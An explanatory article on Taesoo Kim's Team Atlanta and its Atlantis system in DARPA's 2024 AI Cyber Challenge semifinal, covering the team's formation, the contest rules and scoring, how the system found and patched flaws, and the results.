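# Taesoo Kim and Team Atlanta in the 2024 semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

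## How Taesoo Kim's team formed and what it planned to build

Team Atlanta, led by the computer scientist Taesoo Kim, is a group of security researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the South Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH. In August 2024 it won $2 million and became one of seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a US government contest for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2024), tested nearly 40 systems on copies of five widely used open-source programs and announced the result at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 in Las Vegas. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, also found a flaw in the SQLite database that the organisers had not planted, the only such find in the round.

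### The vocabulary of the contest

AIxCC's organisers call the competing programs, including Atlantis, cyber reasoning systems. A cyber reasoning system takes in source code and returns evidence of flaws, along with repairs, without its makers' intervention. It can use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text and code, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, for part of the work. For example, it can use the model to explain a function, suggest an input or write a patch.

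The software under test consists of challenge projects, which are modified copies of real open-source programs. In the semifinal these were the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the automation server Jenkins, the file parser Apache Tika and SQLite. The organisers planted synthetic vulnerabilities in them. For example, they might remove the line in Nginx that checks the length of incoming text. A real-world vulnerability is a flaw that was already in the original software, like the one in SQLite.

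The other terms are easier to follow with an example. In its introductory post from August 2024, Team Atlanta describes a Linux kernel flaw that developers had fixed in 2021 and that the AIxCC organisers later handed out as an example. The flaw was in how the kernel handled a message containing a cryptographic key and two lengths, one for the message's data and one for the key. The kernel reserved memory based on the data length, then copied in the number of bytes given by the key length, without comparing the two. A sender who gave a small data length and a large key length could make the kernel write past the end of the reserved memory.

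- **Static analysis** is examining source code for flaws without running it. A researcher found the kernel bug this way, using a tool called CodeQL to search for places where a 16-bit number sets the size of reserved memory. The researcher expected an arithmetic overflow and came upon the missing check instead.
- **Fuzzing** is running the software on great numbers of automatically varied inputs until something fails. Here a fuzzer would send the kernel one slightly altered message after another.
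- A **harness** is a small program that feeds supplied data into one part of the software. The AIxCC harness for Linux reads a block of bytes and passes it to the kernel as network messages, so a fuzzer has only the bytes to vary.
- A **sanitizer** is a checker that reports forbidden behaviour in a running program. Writing past the end of reserved memory doesn't always cause a crash, but a sanitizer such as AddressSanitizer, a standard tool for C programs, catches it as it happens.
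- A **proof of vulnerability** is an input that triggers the flaw through the harness so that a sanitizer reports it. For this bug it would be a block of bytes containing a message with an oversized key length.
- The **bug-introducing commit** is the recorded change to the source code that brought the flaw in, in this case the change that added the unchecked copy.

### AIxCC and the Cyber Grand Challenge

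The White House (2023) launched AIxCC on 9 August 2023 as a contest to find and fix software vulnerabilities with AI, run by DARPA with almost $20 million in prizes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to make their technology available. According to DARPA, each team in the semifinal received only $5,000 in language model credits from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, plus credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud, while each finalist later received $50,000 in model credits from each of those three model companies to develop its system for the final. The health research agency ARPA-H, often described as a co-founder, joined in March 2024, bringing more prize money and contacts in health care, according to DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025). By then DARPA had raised the planned prizes to $29.5 million.

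DARPA had already run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, a hacking tournament played entirely by machines. DARPA (2015) counted 104 registered teams, seven of which reached the final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of AIxCC that Kim co-wrote, identifies two main differences between the contests. The earlier one used binaries (compiled programs without their source code) on a purpose-built operating system, while AIxCC uses real open-source projects in C and Java. AIxCC also supplies language models, which were not available in 2016. The change of target increases the scale considerably. The 2016 system offered programs only seven system calls (requests a program can make of its operating system), while Linux has more than 400.

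According to Team Atlanta's post, many of its members had competed in the earlier contest as part of Crspy, where they handled bug finding and exploit generation. Crspy was the machine, and the team behind it was disekt, from Athens, Georgia. The programme for that contest's final, DARPA's *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, lists nine disekt members. *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's final report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), lists three of those nine, Kim, Yeongjin Jang and Insu Yun, among its 46 authors. "Many" may therefore overstate the number, unless the 2024 roster was rather different from the report's author list.

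What they took away from 2016 had to do with scoring. In each round, and for each program it defended, a system's score was a product:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the defended program still worked and ran quickly. Security was 2 if the program stayed safe and 1 if it didn't. Evaluation ran from 1 to 2 and rewarded proofs of flaws in opponents' software. A system that left its program alone, suffered no successful attack and attacked nobody would get 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 points out of a possible 4. That is more than the 0.4 × 2 × 2 = 1.6 points for a system with perfect security and perfect attacks whose clumsy patch cut availability to 0.4.

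Team Atlanta drew the same lesson in its post. Systems that reacted to events and protected their availability tended to outscore those that put effort into fixing bugs, because exploitation was so much harder than patching that leaving a flaw unpatched often brought no penalty. The blogger fuzyll, who went through the final's raw data, reports that the winning machine, Mayhem, did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because data was reaching it too slowly. Mayhem had earlier rounds in which to build a lead, so its win doesn't prove that inactivity was the best strategy, but the scoring certainly penalized inactivity very little. The lesson for the next contest was to work out what the rules would reward and build for that.

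### Kim, his laboratory and the team

Kim earned his first degree at KAIST and, in 2014, his doctorate at MIT, then became a professor at Georgia Tech. According to Georgia Tech's *Taesoo Kim*, he researches how to find and remove vulnerabilities in complex systems, from operating systems and compilers to hardware. At the time of the semifinal he was also a vice president of Samsung Research, the electronics company's research arm. He has since moved to Microsoft. Its author page, *Taesoo Kim posts*, lists him as on leave from Georgia Tech and as vice president of security research in "Agentic Security", which concerns AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, an interview from the summer of 2026, Kim said he had joined about six months earlier with several members of Team Atlanta. He also leads a new Microsoft group called FORGE Labs.

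The team began as a group of friends. By the team's own account, people from Kim's laboratory at Georgia Tech joined with Zellic, a security firm that audits software for clients, after the White House announcement, and they began preparing in October 2023. They did not yet know the format of the competition, which programming languages it would involve, or what would count as proof of a bug.

In December 2023 DARPA opened registration and changed the funding. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023) described a Small Business Track with up to seven awards of $1 million each and a deadline of 15 January 2024. Zellic left Team Atlanta around the turn of the year to apply. Georgia Tech, as a university, and Samsung, as a multinational, were not eligible. On 11 March DARPA (2024) named Zellic among the seven winners.

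Zellic had proposed a system of LLM agents that split a goal into smaller goals and hand them to further agents, arguing that language models reason well about small pieces of code but badly about large ones. Zellic did not reach the final, but four of the other six small-business award winners did (Shellphish, Trail of Bits, Lacrosse and 42-b3yond-6ug). The award may have helped them, though the judges had presumably also picked strong teams. Team Atlanta reached the final without the award, with support from Georgia Tech, Samsung and other sponsors.

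Accounts of the team's membership differ slightly. The team's August 2024 post lists six institutions: Georgia Tech, the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), Samsung Research, Samsung Research America, KAIST and POSTECH. A Georgia Tech article from just before the semifinal leaves out GTRI and Samsung Research America but adds New York University, as do Samsung (2024) and KAIST's *Professor Yun Insu's Lab (as a Part of Team Atlanta) Advances*. The final report of 2025 lists only Georgia Tech, Samsung Research, KAIST and POSTECH. GTRI and Samsung Research America are offshoots of organisations already on the list, so their omission mostly reflects how the institutions were counted. In its post, the team doesn't include New York University among the six members but thanks "KAIST/NYU" as a sponsor, which suggests that the university's part was small or indirect.

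Sources also differ on the team's size. Georgia Tech's article before the event gives 25 members. Two weeks later, in Georgia Tech's *Cybersecurity Team Wins $2 Million in Grand Challenge Semi-Final*, Kim put the number at over 30 students and researchers, and Samsung also said more than 30. Either people joined late or the count after the win used a looser definition of membership.

The core of the team came from Georgia Tech and consisted of Kim and current and former doctoral students from his laboratory. *AIxCC Finalists*, by the university research institute ACTION, also lists doctoral students of another professor, Wenke Lee. KAIST contributed the laboratory of Insu Yun, Kim's teammate in 2016. The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST-Inclusive Consortium Advances to Finals of US AI Security Competition* identifies three of its students, Haein Lee, Hyeon Heo and Minwoo Baek, in the team photograph.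 Samsung contributed engineers and an in-house language model for code. The announcements name nobody from POSTECH or New York University.

Accounts other than Samsung's suggest that the team came out of Kim's laboratory. Samsung said in its release that it formed the team, which is possible because Kim was a Samsung executive. A year later, in Georgia Tech's *All In for AI Cyber Challenge Finals in Las Vegas*, Kim said that everyone on the team came "originally from Georgia Tech in one way or another".

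### The first plan and Skynet

The team considered how the 2016 contest had been scored and tried to guess what AIxCC would reward. DARPA wanted to promote AI and to distinguish AIxCC from the earlier contest, where fuzzing had been dominant. The team therefore expected the rules to favour static analysis and heavy use of LLMs, and planned to use LLMs at every stage of its system.

This rested on a distinction Kim still stresses between pointing to a suspicious line of code and the much harder task of constructing an input that reaches the line and triggers the flaw. In the kernel example, a CodeQL query led to the bug, but triggering it requires setting up the right network protocol and then crafting the key length precisely. Fuzzing is better at triggering bugs, since a fuzzer that hits a bug already has the input that caused it. Language models looked more promising for reading code and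 spotting flaws. If AIxCC rewarded spotting flaws, an LLM-based system would do well.

The team also planned to fine-tune an existing model, training it further on specialised material. It expected to face more than ten programming languages and wanted a model trained specifically on bugs. The training material would consist of the commits that introduced and fixed past flaws, along with written descriptions and public exploits where these existed. The team intended the model to reason better than a general model about security bugs, their repairs and the inputs likely to trigger them.

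Testing either idea required data, so the team split into three groups. One built the static analysis from LLM prompts and agents. Another assembled a benchmark of flawed C programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge and OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. The third collected publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and paired each with its patch and inputs that trigger it, to fine-tune either Samsung's own code model or an open-source one.

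According to the post, all three parts were done within four or five months. The prototype, an LLM-based cyber reasoning system named Skynet, performed "surprisingly well" on the benchmark, and fine-tuning on a smaller dataset showed some promise, for instance on Python. The post includes no scores for either result.

Kim later gave a much less favorable account of the models in a podcast interview, OpenSSF's *From Skeptics to Believers* (2026). He said that at the start of the contest the team had tested every available LLM service on its own benchmark and found them "all not usable at all". Replacing names in the source code with meaningless words was enough to confuse the models. He said the team's motto was to avoid LLMs and show what traditional techniques could do, and that the team changed its mind only around the semifinal.

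The two accounts can be partly reconciled. Skynet combined language models with static analysis, and could have done respectably where a model alone failed. But a motto of leaving LLMs alone doesn't fit a plan to use them at every stage. The 2024 post is better evidence of what the team planned, because it was written closer to the events and describes the division of work in detail. However, its only assessment of the models' quality is a single adverb, written in the week after the team qualified, and Kim had less reason to understate their abilities in 2026, after winning with their help. Most likely the team did plan to rely on language models in the winter of 2023, got mixed results, and later remembered the disappointment more clearly than the plan. AIxCC kicked off on 29 March 2024, and the rules that came out that spring required triggering inputs after all, so the team returned to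 fuzzing.

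## How the semifinal rules changed Atlantis

DARPA published near-final rules for the semifinal on 19 April 2024, in version 3 of its *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide*. Team Atlanta had to abandon most of its first plan because the rules required a system to trigger flaws, not just point them out, to score, and banned fine-tuned models.

### One submission from start to finish

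Each challenge project reached the competing systems as a Git repository, which holds source code and a record of its changes. The organisers had replaced the original software's history with one large initial commit, followed by smaller commits that they had written or adapted. There were fewer than 100 of these smaller commits, according to *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup*, a post by Trail of Bits, another finalist. Only the smaller commits were in scope. Some were harmless, and the others each introduced one planted flaw. Each project also came with scripts for building and running the software, its ordinary tests, and at least one harness. Only flaws in C and Java code counted.

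Suppose the project was the Linux kernel and one of the later commits reintroduced the key-length flaw described earlier. A system first had to submit a proof of vulnerability and a "proof of understanding", which gave the identifier of the commit that introduced the flaw and the name of the sanitizer that should catch it. The flaw also had to be present in the latest version of the code. If the submission scored, the organisers' server returned an identifier for the vulnerability.

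The system could then send a patch (a list of changed lines) labelled with that identifier. The server reported an error if the patch didn't apply or the patched software didn't build, but gave no other feedback. To score, the patch had to pass hidden tests. Some ran inputs known to trigger the flaw, and others checked that the software still worked normally. For its own checks, a system had only the tests that came with the original software.

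DARPA promised the same points for real-world vulnerabilities as for planted ones. The organisers couldn't prepare hidden tests for flaws they didn't know about, so they would assess patches for these after the event. The guide is less clear about where in the code such a flaw had to be to count. Some of the later commits came from the software's real history, and any real flaws in them were plainly in scope. The scope rule excludes flaws in the large initial commit, but a later passage says more generally that systems may find unplanted flaws because the projects are real software. *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024), by the security firm Theori, also a finalist, takes the strict view that bugs already in the base code did not count. On that reading, a find like the SQLite bug could earn points only if a later commit had introduced it.

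### Machines, money and time

Every system ran on three machines, each with 64 virtual processor cores and 256 GB of memory, and had no internet access. It could reach language models only through the organisers' relay, which passed requests to approved models from the companies supporting the contest. DARPA banned custom and fine-tuned models because it wanted to measure what general-purpose models could do. The ban ended the team's fine-tuning project, which had been half of its first plan.

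Trail of Bits (2024) and Theori both give the other limits as four hours and $100 of language model use per challenge. Theori calculated that reading the whole Linux kernel once with the cheapest available model would cost about $130. The time limit was the same for every project, although the kernel has about 20 million lines of code and Apache Tika about 200,000. Team Atlanta later asked for more time on large projects, since building a kernel, starting it and searching its history take much of the four hours.

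According to DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024), teams could try their systems on example challenges from 30 May to 8 July. They had to submit the systems by 15 July, and after that the systems ran without human help.

### The score

A team's score was a product of three terms:

team score = DM × AM × f

f = α·log10(1 + VDS/α) + β·PRS

- **VDS**, the vulnerability discovery score, is the number of different vulnerabilities the system proved.
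- **PRS**, the program repair score, is the number of those it patched successfully.
- **α** and **β** are constants. The larger α is, the more slowly further discoveries lose value, and β is the value of one patch.
- **DM** is the diversity multiplier, which rewards finding and patching different kinds of flaw.
- **AM** is the accuracy multiplier, which penalises bad submissions.

The guide gives no values for α and β. If both are 1, a system that finds one flaw and patches it gets f = log10(2) + 1 = 1.30, more than the log10(6) = 0.78 for a system that finds five flaws and patches none.

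However, the result depends on the constants. With α = 10 and β still 1, the five discoveries are worth 1.76 and the single repaired flaw is worth 1.41. DARPA said it wanted to put more weight on repair, and an example in its draft rules of 13 December 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)*, fits that aim. In that example, a system that finds every flaw but patches none gets at most 16.6 points out of 50, fewer than one that finds and patches a quarter of them.

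The April guide was stricter about patches than the December draft. Under the draft, a patch that broke one feature would still have earned half credit, and tidy code would have earned a 5% bonus. The April guide removed the bonus, and a patch scored 1 if it stopped the flaw and passed every hidden functionality test, and 0 otherwise.

The diversity multiplier uses the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw:

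DM = 1 + log10(1 + found) / (2·log10(1 + all)) + log10(1 + patched) / (2·log10(1 + all))

Here "found" and "patched" are the numbers of flaw classes in which the system found or patched at least one flaw, and "all" is the number of classes in the round. A system that finds flaws in three of eight classes and patches a flaw in one has a DM of 1 + 0.602/1.908 + 0.301/1.908 = 1.47. The multiplier runs from 1 to 2, and the first few classes add the most. With eight classes in the round, finding a flaw in a first class adds 0.16, while finding one in the eighth adds 0.03.

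The accuracy multiplier is

AM = φ × σ((δ − inaccurate submissions) / μ)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The constant δ sets the number of bad submissions at which the curve is steepest, μ sets how steep it is, and φ scales the result so that a system with no bad submissions has an AM of 1. With δ = 10 and μ = 3, again assumed values, two bad submissions cut the score by about 3% and ten cut it by almost half.

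An inaccurate submission could be:

- a proof of vulnerability that revealed nothing
- a second proof of a vulnerability the system had already found
- a patch that scored zero
- any second patch for the same vulnerability.

Badly formatted submissions carried no penalty. The penalty was meant to stop systems from guessing or using the server's replies to extract information about the challenges. It affected patching most, because a system didn't find out whether its first patch had worked and was penalized for a second attempt either way.

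With the assumed values, a system that found three flaws in three classes, patched one and made two bad submissions would score 1.47 × 0.97 × 1.60 = 2.29. A high score might not have been enough, because the rules also required finalists to beat a baseline built from publicly available tools. DARPA later said that placing in the top seven required finding more than one vulnerability, in more than one class.

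### Proof of vulnerability

In its August 2024 post, Team Atlanta described five things it had misunderstood about the contest. The one that set it back most concerned proof of a vulnerability, which had to be an input that triggered the flaw. The team had expected credit for identifying flawed code, so its early system ran static analysis tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep over a project and had a language model filter the results. The filtering was needed because the model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, could take in only 16,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time.

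The Linux flaw, CVE-2021-43267, shows how different the two tasks are. SentinelOne's *CVE-2021-43267*, written by the researcher who discovered the flaw, describes a CodeQL query a few lines long that returned 60 places in the kernel. The researcher looked briefly at a few of them, and one stood out because the code compared the two lengths only after it had copied the data, too late to prevent the damage.

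Triggering the flaw takes much more. It is in TIPC, a protocol for messages between machines in a cluster. Linux doesn't load TIPC by default, so someone has to load it and configure it to run over a network connection. The sizes in the message's header must then be consistent with each other and with the actual packet, or the kernel discards the message before reaching the faulty copy operation. The message must also be of the type that carries keys, with the oversized key length right after a 32-byte field for the name of the encryption method.

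In the contest, all of this had to fit into the block of bytes that the harness read. The block started with a number of commands, each sending either a network packet or a message to configure kernel networking. A successful input would presumably have contained the right configuration messages followed by the right packet. A language model that flagged the copy as suspicious would have done only as well as the CodeQL query and earned nothing.

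Because a fuzzer proves that a bug exists by producing an input that triggers it, the team moved from static analysis led by language models towards fuzzing. It put most of its engineering effort into Linux, and Atlantis could eventually find and patch CVE-2021-43267 by itself.

DARPA had already given the same definition in the December draft, and Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* explained it correctly in January 2024. The team nevertheless describes the rule as a surprise that came in the spring, so it either missed the definition or didn't expect it to last. The draft did leave a lot unclear, though, because its Linux example came without a harness. The team's expectation of more than ten programming languages was more reasonable, since Trail of Bits also counted about ten at that stage.

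### Harnesses

Before Team Atlanta saw a harness, it thought the supplied programs and test cases would only hint at which part of the kernel to examine. It expected that Atlantis would have to work out a sequence of system calls and write a complete program that made them. The team built this part of Atlantis around several kernel fuzzers, including its own and the widely used Syzkaller, and added analysis to choose the calls.

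The Linux harness released in April made much of that work unnecessary. It already contained the program and limited which system calls an input could reach, so Atlantis had to analyze the harness and find the right input bytes. The harness format then kept changing. The Jenkins example used a small program written for fuzzing, and a practice project released in May used a shell script. The team concluded that Atlantis would need a language model just to work out how to compile and run each project.

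In June the organisers settled on standard formats: libFuzzer for ordinary C programs and Jazzer for Java, both existing fuzzing tools, and the block-of-bytes format they had already been using for Linux. Because every project now had a known format, the team no longer needed several of its language model components. It admitted that it had wasted engineering time by reacting too eagerly to each change, but also that the standard formats had saved work for every team.

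### Proof of understanding

The team believed that a system would have to name the CWE class of each bug. It spent a long time on prompts asking a language model for the class, given the crashing input, the sanitizer's report and the surrounding code. But one bug can belong to several classes. For example, CVE-2021-43267 is a heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) and an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787), which describe the symptom, and also improper input validation (CWE-20), which describes the cause.

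Other competitors had the same worry. Trail of Bits thought the rules might ask for a CWE number and warned DARPA that overlapping classes could cause valid submissions to be rejected. The December draft had actually asked for the sanitizer, the harness and the lines of code responsible. In the spring the organisers stopped asking for the lines of code and asked for the commit that introduced the bug instead.

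That task was much more mechanical. Given an input that triggers the flaw, a system can test a commit halfway through the history to see whether the flaw is already there, then repeat in the half that must contain the change that introduced it. With 100 commits, this takes about seven tests. Programmers call it bisecting, and it requires no language model. Atlantis had a simple version in the semifinal, which the team said needed a lot of improvement before the final.

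### Patches

The Cyber Grand Challenge had allowed patches that didn't target a particular bug. For example, a system could add a stack canary to every function. A canary is a marker value in memory that reveals an overflow when overwritten, and it blocks many attacks without anyone knowing where the bug is.

AIxCC required patches to fix the flaw itself and leave the software's behaviour intact. The guide bans fixes that merely hide a problem, such as fixing a program that frees the same memory twice by deleting every instruction that frees memory. It also bans patches that help a program avoid the sanitizers. The real repair of CVE-2021-43267 shows what the organisers wanted. It moves the comparison of the two lengths ahead of the copy and rejects messages in which they disagree. Deleting the code that receives keys would also stop the overflow, but the kernel could then no longer receive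 keys.

"Intact" has no formal definition. One maintainer may accept a change that another would refuse, and the competition used hidden tests in place of that judgement. In the semifinal, one of Atlantis's patches stopped the crash and passed every test the system could see, but failed the hidden functionality tests. Under the April rules, it scored zero and counted as an inaccurate submission. The team reported no redesign in response, and when it wrote its post, it still didn't know what had been wrong with the patch.

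### Sanitizers

The team knew what to expect from C programs, where writing outside reserved memory is always wrong and standard sanitizers detect it with few false alarms. Java prevents most such errors, so a Java sanitizer has to look for behaviour that is wrong in context. This is difficult in Jenkins because people use it to run commands, so a command it executes could be an attack or normal use.

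The team first prepared for attacks on web applications, such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a site to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. It expected language models to be good at writing a fuzzer's starting inputs for these attacks. When the organisers announced that they would use Jazzer's sanitizers for Java, the team switched to ordinary fuzzing with Jazzer.

By the summer, Atlantis no longer used language models for most of the jobs the team had planned for them. The post ends with the team ready to explore "the possibility of incorporating LLMs or ML techniques", now that it had a working baseline. Taken literally, this means language models played only a small part in the semifinal system, at least in finding bugs.

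Team Atlanta blamed the rules, writing that the requirement for inputs that trigger bugs strongly discouraged the use of language models to find them. This is only partly convincing, because Theori faced the same requirement and built its system around language models that supported conventional techniques. Theori saw uses for the models in writing test inputs, removing obstacles to fuzzing and sorting the bugs found, and it says it came first in the round. Trail of Bits used them to write starting inputs for its fuzzer. The rules made it pointless to use a model only to spot bugs, but a team could still use one to help trigger them. Team Atlanta had designed its system to use models for spotting bugs and had only a few months to rebuild it.

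### A system could patch only what it had triggered

The study of AIxCC by Zhang and colleagues identifies two weaknesses in the semifinal's design. The first was that each piece of software took engineering work to adapt to the contest, which the organisers reduced in the final by basing every challenge on OSS-Fuzz. The second affected scores directly, because a system could submit a patch only for a vulnerability it had triggered itself. A system that wrote good patches but was poor at finding bugs therefore had little chance to demonstrate that skill.

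The scoring formula made this worse. Repair carried more weight than discovery, but a system could earn repair points only for flaws it had triggered. With α = β = 1, a system that could have repaired five flaws but triggered only one would get 1.30, against 5.78 if it had triggered and repaired all five. In the final, systems could submit patches for flaws they had not triggered, and the organisers tested each patch against every team's triggering inputs.

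Kim initiated and directed the study, Team Atlanta helped pay for it, and six of its authors work for Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest. These ties give little reason to doubt that the rule existed, since it is in the guide and Theori describes it the same way. They matter more for the claim that the rule did harm, because the study names no semifinal team that lost points through it. Its best evidence comes from the final a year later, where three systems repaired flaws in the network program shadowsocks that they had never triggered. The program had five overflows of the same kind in one long function, and a patch written for some of them also fixed the rest. Under the semifinal's rules, those extra repairs would have earned no points.

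## What Atlantis achieved in the semifinal

Atlantis was one of 39 systems that competed in the semifinal, according to Trail of Bits (2024) and The Record's *DARPA awards $14 million to semifinal winners of AI code review competition*. The Record reports that more than 90 teams had entered the contest. Georgia Tech says 42 teams qualified for the semifinal, so three presumably never submitted a system. Each system ran only once. In *Two-year Recap* (2025), lkmidas, a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, recalls that the organisers handed out the five projects one after another during a single day at DEF CON.

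### Results for all teams

Together the systems found 22 of the 59 planted vulnerabilities (37%) and patched 15 (25%). Eleven of the patched flaws were in C code and four were in Java. DARPA announced the counts in August 2024 without saying how many flaws it had planted, which made the results hard to judge. Andrew Carney, who managed AIxCC for DARPA, gave the total a year later in his slides for the final, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*.

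These rates count a flaw as found if any of the 39 systems found it, so an individual system could do far worse than 37%. In principle, two discoveries were enough to reach the final. DARPA awarded each of the seven finalists $2 million but listed them alphabetically and without scores, so the only public claim to a ranking is Theori's statement that it came first.

Together, the teams' systems found and fixed many of the flaws in Nginx and a few in most of the other projects, but struggled with the Linux kernel. David Wheeler (2024) reported these results on a security mailing list a week after the event, based on a chart on the contest dashboard.

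Some of the failures came from trouble building the software and had little to do with finding bugs. 42-b3yond-6ug's system did nothing on one or two projects, and the team later found build errors in its logs that it had never tested for. lkmidas calls this the team's biggest lesson from the round. If other teams had the same trouble, the 37% partly measures how well they had prepared for unfamiliar build scripts.

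### Results for Atlantis

Atlantis earned six achievement badges, five for discovering bugs and one for a patch. Team Atlanta calls the five discoveries "first bloods", a hacking-contest term for being the first to solve something. In a later post, *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*, the team counts six first bloods, evidently including the patch.

The badges don't show how many flaws Atlantis found in total. If each discovery badge stands for a different planted flaw, Atlantis found at least five of the 22, and more if it also found flaws that another system had found first. DARPA's announcement has no team totals. The finalists' table on the AIxCC dashboard sorts results into eight classes of flaw, such as integer overflow and command injection, but doesn't give the number of flaws or the projects they were in.

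The team reported roughly how Atlantis did on two projects, saying it performed relatively well on SQLite and badly on Apache Tika. The organisers had used neither as a practice example. The team suspected that Atlantis struggled with Tika because Tika opens files embedded in other files, but it didn't yet know. It gave no results for Jenkins or Nginx. Atlantis produced at least one successful patch, for which it received the badge, and had one known failure, the patch that failed the hidden tests.

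Atlantis also found the real-world SQLite bug, but the team says that this earned no points and that it qualified on the planted flaws.

### What happened on Linux

Team Atlanta, which had concentrated on Linux, wrote in its announcement that "none of the CRSes [cyber reasoning systems] functioned properly" on the kernel. Carney said in DARPA's announcement that there were discoveries in every project, which, taken literally, conflicts with Team Atlanta's statement.

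The recollections of lkmidas mostly resolve this. He says 42-b3yond-6ug was the only team to find a bug in the Linux project. He isn't a neutral witness, since he was in that team's kernel fuzzing group, and he was writing a year later, but a single discovery fits both Carney's statement and Wheeler's description of the chart. It also suggests that Linux was the one project for which DARPA said no team produced a successful patch.

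On this evidence, Team Atlanta was nearly right about the field, and Atlantis itself found nothing in the Linux kernel. The team had little information when it wrote its post. It complained that competitors could see little of how their systems were running, and it asked what its own Linux system had done.

Atlantis evidently didn't repeat its earlier success with the practice flaw, CVE-2021-43267, in the semifinal. As far as the team could tell, the semifinal project had a single harness much like the practice one, so the format should have been familiar. But the team had months to work on the practice flaw, a documented bug with a public exploit, while Atlantis had four hours in the semifinal to find flaws that nobody had described.

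### How much the language models did

Team Atlanta described the role of LLMs in two very different ways. In its announcement, it said the rules had made many of its LLM components unnecessary and that it would now explore adding LLMs. In its post on the SQLite bug, it called Atlantis an "end-to-end" system based on LLMs, with conventional program analysis assisting the models.

The descriptions are easier to reconcile if finding bugs is treated separately from fixing them. The announcement's explanation of why the team turned to fuzzing is about finding bugs, as is Kim's remark in the OpenSSF podcast interview that the team found many bugs in the semifinal with "all the traditional tools". The post on the SQLite bug is most specific about the models when describing patching. Several LLM agents drafted and revised a patch, and a checking program tested the result. Neither Kim nor the announcement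 contradicts that.

Most likely, fuzzers found most of the bugs and language models wrote the patches. The team 42-b3yond-6ug divided the work the same way. According to lkmidas, its semifinal system combined static analysis and three fuzzers with an LLM agent for patches.

The SQLite post describes one component that doesn't fit this division, a "baby-security-AGI" made up of prompts based on how the team's experts audit code by hand. It may well have been running in the semifinal, but the team credits no particular discovery to it. *Hacking Redefined* describes how the team, after qualifying, tried its LLM agents alongside human players in a Georgia Tech hacking contest. The auditing agents were probably still at an early stage in August 2024.

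The team's 2025 technical report describes dozens of LLM components, but Kim and colleagues state that it covers only the final and the version of Atlantis they entered in it. The semifinal code is better evidence of how the 2024 system worked. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* links to separate semifinal and final releases for all seven finalists, including Team Atlanta, so anyone can check which parts of the 2024 system called a model. Finding out which parts earned the badges would also require logs from the semifinal showing the model requests and the origin of each successful input.

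"LLM-based" is therefore a fair description of how Atlantis wrote patches in the semifinal, but probably an exaggeration of how it found bugs.

### Kim's change of mind

"As hackers we started this competition as AI skeptics," Kim told Georgia Tech (2025) after the final, and said the team now believed in using LLMs for security problems. He explained why in the podcast, which OpenSSF published in February 2026. It was probably recorded in September 2025, because Kim said the technical report would be out in about a week.

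Kim's main evidence was the team's own test, in which models had to understand source code with meaningless names. The team had written the code itself, so no model could have seen it in training. To pass, a model should have to follow the program's logic rather than rely on helpful names or remember published code. The names had confused early models, but when the team tried again around the time of the semifinal, the models understood the code despite repeated attempts to fool them, which Kim says shocked everybody.

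Kim gives no scores and doesn't name the models. The team had started with GPT-3.5 Turbo and was trying GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the time it wrote about the SQLite bug, so a large improvement is plausible. The announcement also supports his timing, because the team was talking about adding LLMs within about a week of qualifying.

His explanation differs from the one the team gave in 2024, which was that the rules discouraged using LLMs to find bugs. But the final also required inputs that triggered the flaws, and Atlantis still used LLMs heavily, so that requirement can't have been the main obstacle. Better models and a much larger budget for running them probably mattered more.

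Kim gives an example of what the language models made possible. Symbolic execution treats a program's input as an unknown and works out, instruction by instruction, what conditions the input must meet for the program to reach a given point. It gets stuck on hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is impractical to reverse, and Nginx uses hashes to compare pieces of text. A language model can recognise such a function and suggest replacing it, for the analysis, with one that returns its input unchanged, so that the symbolic execution can continue.

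Kim remained wary of relying on models alone. He told OpenSSF that they are slow and expensive, and that exchanging everything as free text can create its own security problems. At DEF CON in August 2025, he said that "giving up on traditional tools is not the way to go", quoted in The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025). The winning version of Atlantis combined models with traditional tools. According to Team Atlanta, models only helped a fuzzer in some components, for instance by suggesting inputs, while in others a model explored the code by itself and tried to write an input that would trigger the bug.

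### The final a year later

Team Atlanta won the final in August 2025 with 392.8 points, ahead of second-place Trail of Bits with 219.4. Most of its lead came from patches and "bundles", submissions that correctly linked a flaw's triggering input with its patch or with a report about it. Finding bugs made less difference. In the results that Kim and colleagues reproduce, 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 vulnerabilities, compared with Atlantis's 43, but finished sixth with 105 points because it earned only 14.2 points for patches, while Atlantis earned 171.1.

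The combined results were also much better than in the semifinal:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Competing systems | 39 | 7 |
| Planted vulnerabilities | 59 | 63 |
| Discovered | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real-world vulnerabilities discovered | 1 | 18 |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

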